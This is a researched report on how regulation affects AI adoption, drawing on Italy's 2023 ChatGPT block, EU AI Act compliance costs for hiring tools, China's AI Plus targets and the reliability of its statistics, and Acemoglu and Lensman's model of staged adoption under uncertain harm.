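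For therapy, the comparison depends even more on what help the client would otherwise get. Illinois's ban does the most good when it stops a misleading app from replacing a therapist the client could have seen, and the least when someone who can't get an appointment turns to ChatGPT instead. The state could learn which is more common by surveying people in Illinois and neighbouring states about where they seek help. It could also let a limited number of adults use a tested product such as Therabot, with therapists monitoring conversations as they did in the trial.

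## Does regulation slow adoption? Evidence from Europe

Illinois could measure the effect of its ban by comparing itself with neighbouring states. Economists have made that kind of comparison for Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in spring 2023 while nearby countries still had access. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access on April 28 after addressing the authority's concerns.

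The suspension is useful to researchers because it affected everyone in Italy at once. Normally, keen and skilled people adopt a tool first, so comparing users with non-users partly measures their enthusiasm and skill. But the suspension removed a product altogether, whereas most regulation lets people keep using it and adds to its cost.

### Programmers without ChatGPT

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the most striking early result, a 50% fall in one measure of Italian programmers' output. Written while Italy's block on ChatGPT was still in place, the paper followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The chance that an Italian user released a version of a program for others to download on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%, but only among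 users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only for two working days. The other measures of output showed no significant change.

Some of those programmers may have spent time getting around the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, about 9% more Italians than expected used hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

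Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compares more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant overall change in output, but users in Italy became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that took a long time to detect, though they accept that it may only have distracted them.

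*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found a modest loss. It covered 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Italian users' output, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block and then returned to its earlier level. The average Italian user made about six such contributions a week, so the loss per user was about one and a half contributions over the four weeks.

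Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study missed this effect because it covered only a few days. But the largest fall in their weekly estimates, about 8%, came in the first week of the block, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The studies also differ on beginners, who lost the most output in one and gained in the other. Both covered only public projects, so neither shows what happened to the private code that most companies write. The safest conclusion is that the block had a small effect on programmers, and possibly none.

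### Analysts and share prices

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on adoption, because it estimates how much financial analysts used AI by running their reports through software that detects AI-written text. During the block, analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Their forecasts also became less accurate. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing, which makes a coincidence less likely. The block evidently reduced AI use without ending it, since VPNs were easy to get.

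An early version of this research, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, also looked at firms. Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI underperformed on the stock market by about 8.7% during the block, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The paper reports that smaller and newer companies lost more.

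Four weeks of lost work would not explain a fall that large. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce their value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a long ban or further restrictions, or the estimate may reflect other differences between the companies. In either case, the estimate measures what investors expected, and they were wrong if they expected a long ban.

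### Which hiring tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on sellers and users of AI that it classes as "high-risk". This category covers AI for listed uses, including hiring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate rules for powerful models depend on training compute.

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for products to August 2, 2028. It came into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

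So no employer has had to carry out these duties yet. Current figures on AI use in Europe can reflect firms' expectations about the high-risk rules, but not the effect of complying with them.

A tool isn't high-risk just because a personnel department uses it. The European Commission gives examples:

| What the hiring tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with the job | Yes |
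| Scores applicants' answers in an online test | Yes |
| Uses personal characteristics to choose who sees a job advert | Yes |
| Makes CVs searchable in a database | No |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | No |
| Schedules interviews | No |

The third example covers the kind of job advertising that worried critics of the failed Texas bill. An employer also can't avoid the rules just by having a person make the final choice, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't change how the law classifies a tool, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

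### One employer's duties and costs

Suppose a Dutch logistics company receives 4,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that ranks them. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what it will have to do:

- follow the seller's instructions
- give responsibility for oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it properly
- make sure that any data it feeds into the tool is relevant and sufficiently representative
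- monitor the tool, report serious incidents, and stop using it if it appears to be dangerous
- keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the tool, and tell its own workers and their representatives if the tool will be used on them.

The company must already support its staff in learning about AI, but under the 2026 amendments it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Since August 2026, it has also had to label deepfakes and some AI-written publications (Angene, 2026, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*). Neither duty adds much to the cost of ranking applicants.

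The best available cost estimate is old and fits this company poorly. According to DataGuidance, a study for the Commission estimated that complying with the law as first proposed would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the total investment in it. That implies a product costing about €176,000, far more than many firms would pay for a hiring tool. The seller would also bear most of the expense. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics*, a weaker source, breaks down a total of €29,277 by duty and attributes €7,764 to human oversight, the part closest to what an employer would pay.

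Assume that the ranking tool costs €3,000 a year and saves €2 of a recruiter's time per application. These two figures are invented.

| Extra cost of oversight | Applications a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 |
| €3,882, because recruiters already do half of the checking | 3,441 |
| €7,764 | 5,382 |

The Dutch company would keep the tool if its recruiters already did half the required checking, and give it up if they did none. A company with 50,000 applications would keep it either way. Companies that stop using AI to rank applicants could still use it to search CVs or schedule interviews, so the law may affect how employers use AI more than whether they use it.

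Sellers can spread their share of the cost over their customers. If a seller spends the remaining €21,500 or so, the cost per customer is about €22 with 1,000 customers but nearly €1,100 with 20. A specialist tool for recruiting ship's pilots would therefore become much more expensive than a general one, even if it were no more likely to discriminate.

The amended Act also gives sellers a reason to release products before December 2, 2027. The high-risk duties apply to a tool already on the market before that date only once its design changes significantly, and the seller can keep supplying the same version to new customers. A private employer could buy an old ranking tool in 2029 without taking on the new duties. A seller that substantially improved its tool would lose the exemption. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

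### Products that reached Europe late

Some AI products launched in the EU months later than in other markets. The companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act.

| Product | Reason for the delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information | Launched in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK |
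| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | Meta paused its European plans in June 2024 after the same regulator objected to training on users' posts | Launched in March 2025 with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple said in June 2024 that EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta called European regulation "unpredictable" in July 2024 | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded developers based in the EU |

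These delays are a real drawback, but the companies' explanations also support their side in a dispute with their regulators. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision as an admission that its new features would shut out competitors. The release that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones was also the first to support French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple would probably have needed some of the five months under any law.

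The Llama case is better evidence that uncertainty matters. Meta planned to release the models in the UK, whose privacy law is almost the same as the EU's, so the wording of the law can't fully explain why Meta withheld them from the EU. Its doubts about how EU regulators would apply the law may have mattered more.

A delayed product doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who use AI. Europeans waiting for Meta AI could use ChatGPT, so the delay may have reduced Meta's user numbers more than it reduced AI use in Europe. The missing Llama models probably mattered more to developers who needed to run a model on their own computers, because they had fewer alternatives at the time.

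### The same law in Denmark and Romania

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies. The share that do varies greatly between countries.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| Sweden | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| EU as a whole | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Poland | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Romania | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The AI Act and the EU's privacy law apply in both Denmark and Romania, but Danish firms were eight times as likely as Romanian firms to use AI in 2025. Factors other than these laws must matter a great deal. Across the EU in 2024, 41% of large firms used AI, compared with 11% of small ones. The share was 49% in information and communication and 6% in construction. Skills and management probably matter too, as they seem to in Britain.

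Differences in adoption between EU countries can show that other causes are important, but they can't measure the effect of a law that all the countries share. Suppose EU law had reduced adoption by a fifth everywhere. Without it, 52.5% of Danish firms and 6.5% of Romanian firms would use AI, and Danish firms would still be eight times as likely to do so. Enforcement does vary, because national authorities apply much of the law, and only Italy's authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023. Comparing strict and lenient authorities could therefore be more informative than comparing countries' overall rates.

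Comparisons with the UK and the US avoid that problem but create others. As *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes, the UK has preferred to have existing regulators supervise uses of AI with a light touch. In 2025, about 55% of EU firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 44% of British firms of that size in the survey that Coyle and colleagues used. If lighter rules were decisive, British firms should be well ahead. But the surveys asked different questions, and a question that lists many technologies probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget.

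The US Census Bureau's figure of 18% isn't directly comparable with the EU's 20%, because it includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less and which Eurostat leaves out. Without them, the American figure would probably be higher. Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that regulation caused it, since American firms also differ from European ones in size, industry and access to investment.

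### Do rules deter use or build trust?

There are two plausible accounts of how the AI Act will affect adoption. In the first, its duties make AI more expensive to use, and firms that would have gained only a little from it give up on it. The worked example shows how this could happen to a mid-sized employer. The Italian studies add little support because they examined the effects of a block rather than of higher costs.

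The second account is that firms hold back because they can't tell a good system from a bad one. An employer can't easily find out whether a ranking tool treats women unfairly, and may be sued if the tool does. If the law makes the seller test and document the tool, the employer has less to investigate. Suppose the Dutch company would otherwise pay a consultant €10,000 a year to check the tool. If the seller's evidence made that unnecessary, the company would save €2,236 a year even after paying €7,764 for oversight. One of the AI Act's aims is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI.

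This would help only if buyers could rely on the seller's evidence, which is hard while the standards are unfinished. The European Union has acknowledged that the delay in the standards made the burden heavier than expected. On both accounts, unclear rules discourage use. They differ on what happens once the rules are clear, which nobody has yet measured for the AI Act.

Researchers could use the list of exempt hiring tools to estimate the Act's effect on adoption. After December 2027, they could compare the use of ranking tools, which the duties cover, with the use of scheduling tools, which are exempt, in both the EU and the UK. If scheduling tools spread by 10 percentage points in both places, while ranking tools spread by 10 points in the UK and only 4 in the EU, the 6-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the Act had slowed adoption. If ranking tools instead spread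 faster in the EU, that would support the argument that regulation encourages adoption by increasing trust.

Researchers would need to begin collecting the data well before the deadline. Employers may hurry to buy exempt versions in 2027, which would make adoption look unusually fast before the duties begin and unusually slow afterwards. Sellers may also rename a ranking tool as a search tool, so a survey should ask what the software does with a job application rather than what its seller calls it.

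## How governments speed adoption, with China as the main case

The AI Act exists mainly to protect people, and its effect on adoption is largely a by-product. China's government has made adoption itself a goal. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set percentage targets and deadlines for adoption in a plan called "AI Plus", which covers science, industry, consumer products, welfare, government and international cooperation.

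### What the 70% and 90% count

The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables.

The State Council doesn't explain what the percentages are shares of, and informed readers disagree. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, takes the 2030 target to mean applying AI across 90% of broad parts of the economy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* interprets the 2027 target as covering more than 70% of people in China. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, and got a variety of answers. He thinks nobody could measure the targets even if the wording were clear.

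Penetration depends heavily on what counts as adoption. Suppose 95 of 100 workers own a phone with an AI assistant, 40 use the assistant, and 5 let an agent do part of their job. Penetration is then 95%, 40% or 5%. If people replaced their phones every three years and every new phone had an assistant, ownership would pass 90% within three years, even if nobody thought AI was worth using.

### From a national plan to local projects

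Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, compares such plans to a "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials, companies and universities respond with projects because they expect promotion, subsidies or profit. After the national AI plan of 2017, for example, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund. AI Plus has drawn a similar response. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government copied the 90% target into its own plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). A separate plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 model enterprises.

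The State Council's main measures would affect different parts of a user's costs and benefits.

| What the plan calls for | How it could make AI worth using |
|---|---|
| National pilot bases, where firms try out AI for an industry | Firms share the fixed cost of testing and setup |
| Open-source models | Each use costs less |
| High-quality datasets | Models make fewer mistakes in specialised work |
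| AI teaching at every level of education | Workers learn faster and notice more errors |
| Government purchases | Developers have customers while they improve their products |
| Tolerance for failed trials | Officials and managers risk less by trying |

China had more than 30 pilot bases by December 2026, according to *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, with 20 demonstrations for other firms to copy. Sharing a base could save firms money. Suppose fifty factories each need to spend 500,000 yuan adapting an AI inspection system, and 400,000 yuan of that pays for work that is the same at every factory. Separately, they would spend 25 million yuan in total. If the base did the common work once, the total would be 5.4 million yuan.

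The saving shrinks if every factory is different, which seems to be a real problem. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that the main obstacles in manufacturing are strict data and reliability requirements, varied production and cost, rather than the models themselves.

Singer and Sheehan doubted in 2025 that China had enough money for the plan. Local governments were earning less from land sales, and investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, according to Sheehan's data. Singer adds that the payment and delivery apps of the 2010s already worked when investors paid to spread them, whereas a hospital may need months or years to fit AI into its work. The best counterargument is Sheehan's own point that the plan gives officials political cover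 for cheap experiments they would otherwise be afraid to try.

### How far to trust the figures

China's official count of generative AI users has almost tripled since the end of 2024. The table combines three Xinhua reports on figures from the China Internet Network Information Center: *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) and *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

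| Date | Users | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% |

The largest increase came before the plan. China gained 266 million users in the first half of 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful free model. It gained only 87 million in the next six months. The plan therefore can't have started the growth, though it may have helped to sustain it.

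A private count makes the official total believable. TechNode (2026) reports that the research company QuestMobile found 499 million monthly users of AI apps in May 2026, excluding people who used only AI built into phones and other apps. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) notes that the official total is also an estimate. Most of the use is light, however. QuestMobile's average user opened AI apps 93 times a month and spent 183 minutes in them, or about two minutes each time. According to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), the official report found that 76% of users asked AI questions and 38% used it to work on text.

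The figures for industry are much less reliable. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, says AI's penetration rate in "key industries" is over 80%, but Xinhua gives no definition of the rate. It could be the share of firms that use AI at all or the share of industries where any firm does. The agency also counts more than 10,000 advanced "smart factories". China has roughly half a million industrial firms above the official size cut-off, so if no firm had more than one such factory, about 2% of firms would have one. Both figures can be accurate if most industrial firms have tried AI but few have rebuilt their production around it.

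Comparing countries is even harder. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) found no consistent measure of the share of working-age people who use AI in each country, so it estimated that share from data that Microsoft's own software collects. The estimates are probably least accurate where people mostly use Chinese apps on their phones.

### How China also restrains AI

A company must satisfy China's internet regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public. According to Sheehan, the regulator in effect blocked wide releases for the first eight months of 2023, then made companies wait months for what amounted to a licence. It began moving to simpler registration in 2024. These controls apply once a company offers a service to the public, regardless of how capable the model is or how many people use it.

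The regulator's main concern is political content. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened on June 4, 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. The model avoided answering. Rules on political content hardly affect a factory's inspection system, which produces no such content. They mostly burden general chatbots, which have still gained hundreds of millions of users, so the rules delayed mass use but did not prevent it.

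Since September 2025, AI services in China have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and embed hidden labels in the files. Labeling costs little and doesn't stop people from using the product.

Chinese labour law makes it more expensive to replace workers with AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company began collecting map data with AI and dismissed an employee who used older methods. Arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it couldn't claim that unforeseeable circumstances had forced it to end the contract. In 2026, a Hangzhou court ruled for a worker who had refused a lower-paid post after AI took over their job. An employer that loses such a case normally has to pay twice the usual severance or take the worker back. Employers can still give AI to the staff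 they keep. The government may want this, since under AI Plus, officials must also assess risks to employment.

China could tighten regulation again. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces a cycle from minimal regulation before 2020 to a crackdown on technology companies, then a loosening from late 2022 to help the economy. Sheehan thinks many investors are still wary after the crackdown, so official enthusiasm for AI may attract less of their money than it once did.

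### Does spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known argument that countries became economic leaders by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, rather than by being first to invent them (Ding 2024, *China's AI Implementation Gap*). These technologies keep improving, have a wide range of uses and depend on further innovation in the industries that adopt them.

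Ding's main comparison covers the United States, Britain and Germany between 1870 and 1914. American firms adapted machine tools, which cut and shape metal, to almost every branch of industry. The tools could make parts so alike that workers no longer had to file each one to fit, and manufacturers of one product could borrow the method from makers of another. Ding considers this widespread use a key reason the American economy kept growing faster than its two rivals, even though the United States did not dominate the most important inventions in electricity and chemicals, the new industries of the time.

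On this view, China's weakness has been adoption. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, divided the indicators in a 2020 global index into two groups. China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. These figures are old, and some of the diffusion indicators, such as links between universities and businesses, measure conditions for adoption rather than adoption itself. Sheehan disagrees with Ding. He thinks China has spread technology very successfully over the past 20 years.

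The history also leaves cause and effect uncertain. A fast-growing country can afford more machines, so wide adoption may be partly a result of growth. Sheehan suspects that China's economic boom drove its technology boom of the 2010s at least as much as the reverse. There have been too few industrial revolutions to settle this by comparing countries.

A more serious objection is that being first could matter more with AI than it did with machine tools. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, sides with Ding but describes the opposing view, in which AI resembles the early nuclear age and the first country to reach the frontier gains an overwhelming advantage. Machine tools could help make other machine tools but couldn't design better ones, whereas AI already does a growing share of AI research. A country that was months ahead might use that time to extend its lead. Ding accepts part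 of this. He limits his argument to economic growth and says that innovation may rightly come first in judging military power or control of supply chains. His theory is therefore a good reason to promote adoption, but not to stop watching the frontier.

### Public money for skills and data

If Ding is right, training matters more than building another research laboratory. Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* draws on his work to explain how the United States overcame Germany's lead in chemical inventions by training more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries in many industries. Governments have a reason to pay for such training because employers tend to provide too little. A firm that teaches a worker to use AI loses most of the benefit if the worker leaves for a competitor.

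Deciding whom to train is harder. Ding compared AI education by counting universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. That is a reasonable test of who can train AI engineers, but nurses and accountants can learn to use AI from teachers who haven't published AI research. Ding's advice to the US Senate fits these users better. He recommended support for community colleges, and for centres and field staff that help small businesses adopt AI.

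The economic justification for public data is different. Many firms can use the same dataset without depleting it, so it is wasteful for each to collect its own. AI Plus calls for the lawful release of copyrighted material from publicly funded projects, and Wang reports that China has built more than 120,000 high-quality datasets. That number doesn't show whether anyone uses them. A count of the firms that had improved a product with public data would be more informative.

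### Laws that settle a doubt

A government can also speed adoption at little expense by settling a legal question. Narayanan and Kapoor give two American examples, one of which is the ESIGN Act of 2000. Before it passed, a company that let customers sign contracts online couldn't be sure that every court would enforce them. The Act stopped courts from rejecting a signature or contract solely because it was electronic. It didn't require anyone to sign online, and it didn't cover wills, divorce papers or eviction notices.

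Suppose an online signature saves a firm $10, but the firm loses $2,000 if a court rejects it. With a 1% chance of rejection, the firm loses an average of $10 per contract by going online. If the law cuts that chance to 0.1%, the firm gains an average of $8 per contract, although the software hasn't changed. The Act's actual effect is hard to isolate because many states were passing similar laws and internet use was growing quickly.

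The 2016 drone rules replaced individual permission with standard conditions. Until then, a business generally needed its own exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration and a licensed pilot. Under the new rules, an operator could pass a written test and start work if the drone was small, stayed in sight and normally flew below 400 feet. This suited photographers and roof inspectors, but companies still needed special permission to deliver parcels over long distances. The rules therefore influenced which uses spread and how fast, though falling prices probably also contributed to the growth.

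China did something similar for chatbots in 2023. Its draft rules required training data and AI output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. After companies and academics objected, the final version required effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted companies' internal research, as Schneider and Mittelsteadt describe. Developers could then comply without relying on the regulator to overlook their mistakes.

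Clear law speeds adoption only where legal doubt was holding it back. It doesn't help a factory whose AI misses too many defects. A clear law can also reduce use, as with Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

### What a target for use can miss

Chinese officials have already adopted AI without using it much. In early 2025, state-owned companies and local governments rushed to buy "all-in-one machines", computers sold with DeepSeek's model already installed. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, Ding's summary of reporting by the Chinese outlet Leiphone, says that many early buyers mainly wanted to announce that they had adopted DeepSeek. They gave little thought to which version would be worth its price or what software it needed. Of the suppliers Leiphone asked, only one leading vendor had a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines.

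Repeat purchases show more reliably than first purchases that a buyer has passed the adoption threshold, especially if the buyer spends its own money. A government that wanted useful adoption could track renewals, hours of use or the number of faulty products that AI catches. Officials could still manipulate these figures, but that would take more effort than claiming success in a press release.

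Targets can also lead institutions to adopt AI before they are ready. The Taipei Times (2025) suggests that many of China's reported uses of AI may stem from a wish to meet government performance indicators, and notes that some Chinese medical researchers asked whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon".

The speed of adoption matters most for harms that take time to appear. Suppose 100 hospitals start using a tool that gradually makes doctors worse at spotting a disease without it, and researchers need a year to notice. If the number of hospitals doubles every year, 200 will be using the tool by then, but if it doubles every three months, 1,600 will. Fast adoption is less of a problem for a rare fault that is obvious as soon as it happens, because heavier use also reveals the fault sooner.

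Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first, while education, health care and public administration should move more steadily. A single national percentage target gives officials no reason to follow that order, because an AI agent in a hospital counts as much as one in a warehouse.

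## Adopting slowly to learn about harms

It makes sense for warehouses to adopt AI before hospitals if mistakes in hospitals are harder to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) turned this idea into a rule for when each sector of an economy should switch to a new technology.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with a safe old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, but nobody knows at first. If it does, they come to light at an unpredictable time, in an event called a "disaster". Sectors using the new technology then suffer damage every year, and only some of them can return to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

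Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that a technology is harmful. If the probability that it is harmful starts at 20%, and a harmful technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster, the probability falls to 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty. A sector that waits to adopt the technology therefore gives up some output but can decide later with better information.

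### When a sector should switch

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and new technology | 100, 150 |
| q | Natural logarithm of Q_N ÷ Q_O, so e^(−q) = Q_O ÷ Q_N | e^(−q) = 2/3 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector, whose yearly output with it is α × Q_N | 1 |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth in the quality of each technology | 0.02, 0.04 |
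| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 0.06 |
| μ | Current chance that the technology is harmful | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which a disaster arrives, if the technology is harmful | 0.05 |
| η | Chance that a sector can't switch back after a disaster | 0.5 |
| δ | Size of the damage, which costs the sector δ × Q_N a year | Varies by sector |
| L | Damage level below which a sector should adopt | To be calculated |

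A sector should adopt the new technology if its δ is below L, where

(L − α) ÷ (ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q)) ÷ (μλη) − e^(−q) ÷ (ρ − g_O)

With the numbers in the table, L is 2.0. An example sector shows why. Switching raises its output this year from 100 to 150, a gain of 50. The yearly risk that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. In that case it loses its old output for good, which is worth 100 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02) = 2,500 today. It also suffers damage greater than its new output. If δ is 2, the excess is 150 a year and grows by 4% a year, which is worth 150 ÷ (0.06 − 0.04) = 7,500 today. The total loss is 10,000, and 0.5% of that is 50, the same as this year's gain. The sector should therefore switch now if its δ is below 2 and wait if it is higher.

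The next table changes one number at a time. It assumes that δ is spread evenly between 1 and 5 across sectors.

| Change | L | Share of sectors that should adopt now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 25% |
| The new technology improves by 5% a year instead of 4% | 1.5 | 13% |
| The chance that it is harmful is 40% instead of 20% | 1.33 | 8% |
| It is already twice as good as the old technology | 2.75 | 44% |
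| The chance of being unable to switch back is 25% instead of 50% | 3.33 | 58% |

The last row suggests that instead of delaying adoption, a government could make AI easier to remove, for instance by requiring hospitals to keep staff trained in the old method. It could then safely allow much more AI use. But it could do little to make an open-weight model easier to remove, because the developer can't withdraw it.

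### Why faster improvement can mean slower adoption

The second row of that table, the model's most surprising result, follows from the assumption that damage grows with the technology's quality, since a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. When growth rises from 4% to 5%, the excess damage in the sector with a δ of 2 has a present value of 150 ÷ (0.06 − 0.05) = 15,000 instead of 7,500. The expected loss rises to 87.5, while this year's gain stays at 50. Faster growth also makes the technology's distant future more valuable, so a short delay gives up a smaller part of its total value.

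This comparison assumes that in both cases the new technology is 50% better today and the chance of harm is 20%. Over time, faster growth also improves the new technology more, which is a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this second effect can outweigh the first only for a limited period.

Their quantitative example includes both effects. Both technologies start at the same quality, and the old one improves by 2% a year. The discount rate is 4%, δ ranges from 1 to 5, and half of the sectors can't switch back. They set the chance of harm at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms too. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. With these numbers, the rule gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted the new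 technology, assuming no disaster.

| Years from the start | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology is slightly ahead at first, then falls well behind. Both paths start slowly and speed up as people become confident that no disaster is coming.

These figures shouldn't guide an actual timetable. Much of the difference arises because 3.8% growth is so close to the 4% discount rate. In the model, damage keeps growing forever, so the same initial damage adds up to seven times as much with 3.8% growth as with 2.6%. If growth later slowed, or if someone found a remedy after twenty years, the total would be much smaller and the case for waiting weaker.

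The result also disappears if damage doesn't grow as the technology improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), where damage is a fixed amount, faster improvement always justifies faster adoption. They think the assumption of growing damage fits AI better. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since stronger models can break into better-defended networks, but less so for a hiring tool, which may discriminate less as it improves. The result also reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, though some delay can still be worthwhile there.

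### Why firms adopt too early

A firm considers only the part of the damage that it would bear itself, which Acemoglu and Lensman call γ. It therefore adopts when γ is below L, even if δ is far above L. AI that flooded social media with disinformation, for example, might be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for the platforms. By contrast, a warehouse company whose robots failed might bear all the damage itself. The table uses the numbers from the first example.

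| | Social media | Warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to society (δ) | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Part that the firm bears (γ) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Firm's gain this year, minus its expected loss | 30 | 15 |
| Society's gain this year, minus its expected loss | −37.5 | 15 |
| Yearly tax that corrects the firm's choice | 67.5 | 0 |

The right tax for each sector is the expected damage that its firms would otherwise ignore:

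tax = μλη × (δ − γ) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)

With a tax of 67.5, the social media firm would lose 37.5 by adopting, the same amount society would lose, so it would wait. A uniform tax would have to exceed 30 to keep the technology out of social media, but any uniform tax above 15 would also keep it out of warehouses, where it does more good than harm. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector without changing the order in which sectors adopt, so it can produce the best outcome only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also those whose firms have the most to lose.

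A government can change the order in which sectors adopt AI by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and making the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though unlike Utah's, it covers whole sectors. They prove that if firms in every sector ignore some damage, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation. They say the policy resembles the EU AI Act's high-risk list, which also depends on what people use AI for.

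Either policy requires officials to estimate the damage in each sector before it happens, and the tax also depends on the chance of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that these values are hugely uncertain. The tax should eventually fall to zero only if society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves (λ greater than g_N). Officials who set the tax today would have to keep revising it.

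It is also uncertain whether firms are adopting AI too fast. In the model, firms know exactly what the technology is worth and can switch at no cost, but actual firms have to train staff and reorganise, and some may be waiting for better AI models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a single firm's decision, shows that rapid progress can make AI more valuable without making it wise to commit to today's version. If such obstacles already hold a sector below its best level of adoption, a tax on the damage that firms ignore could push adoption further below that level.

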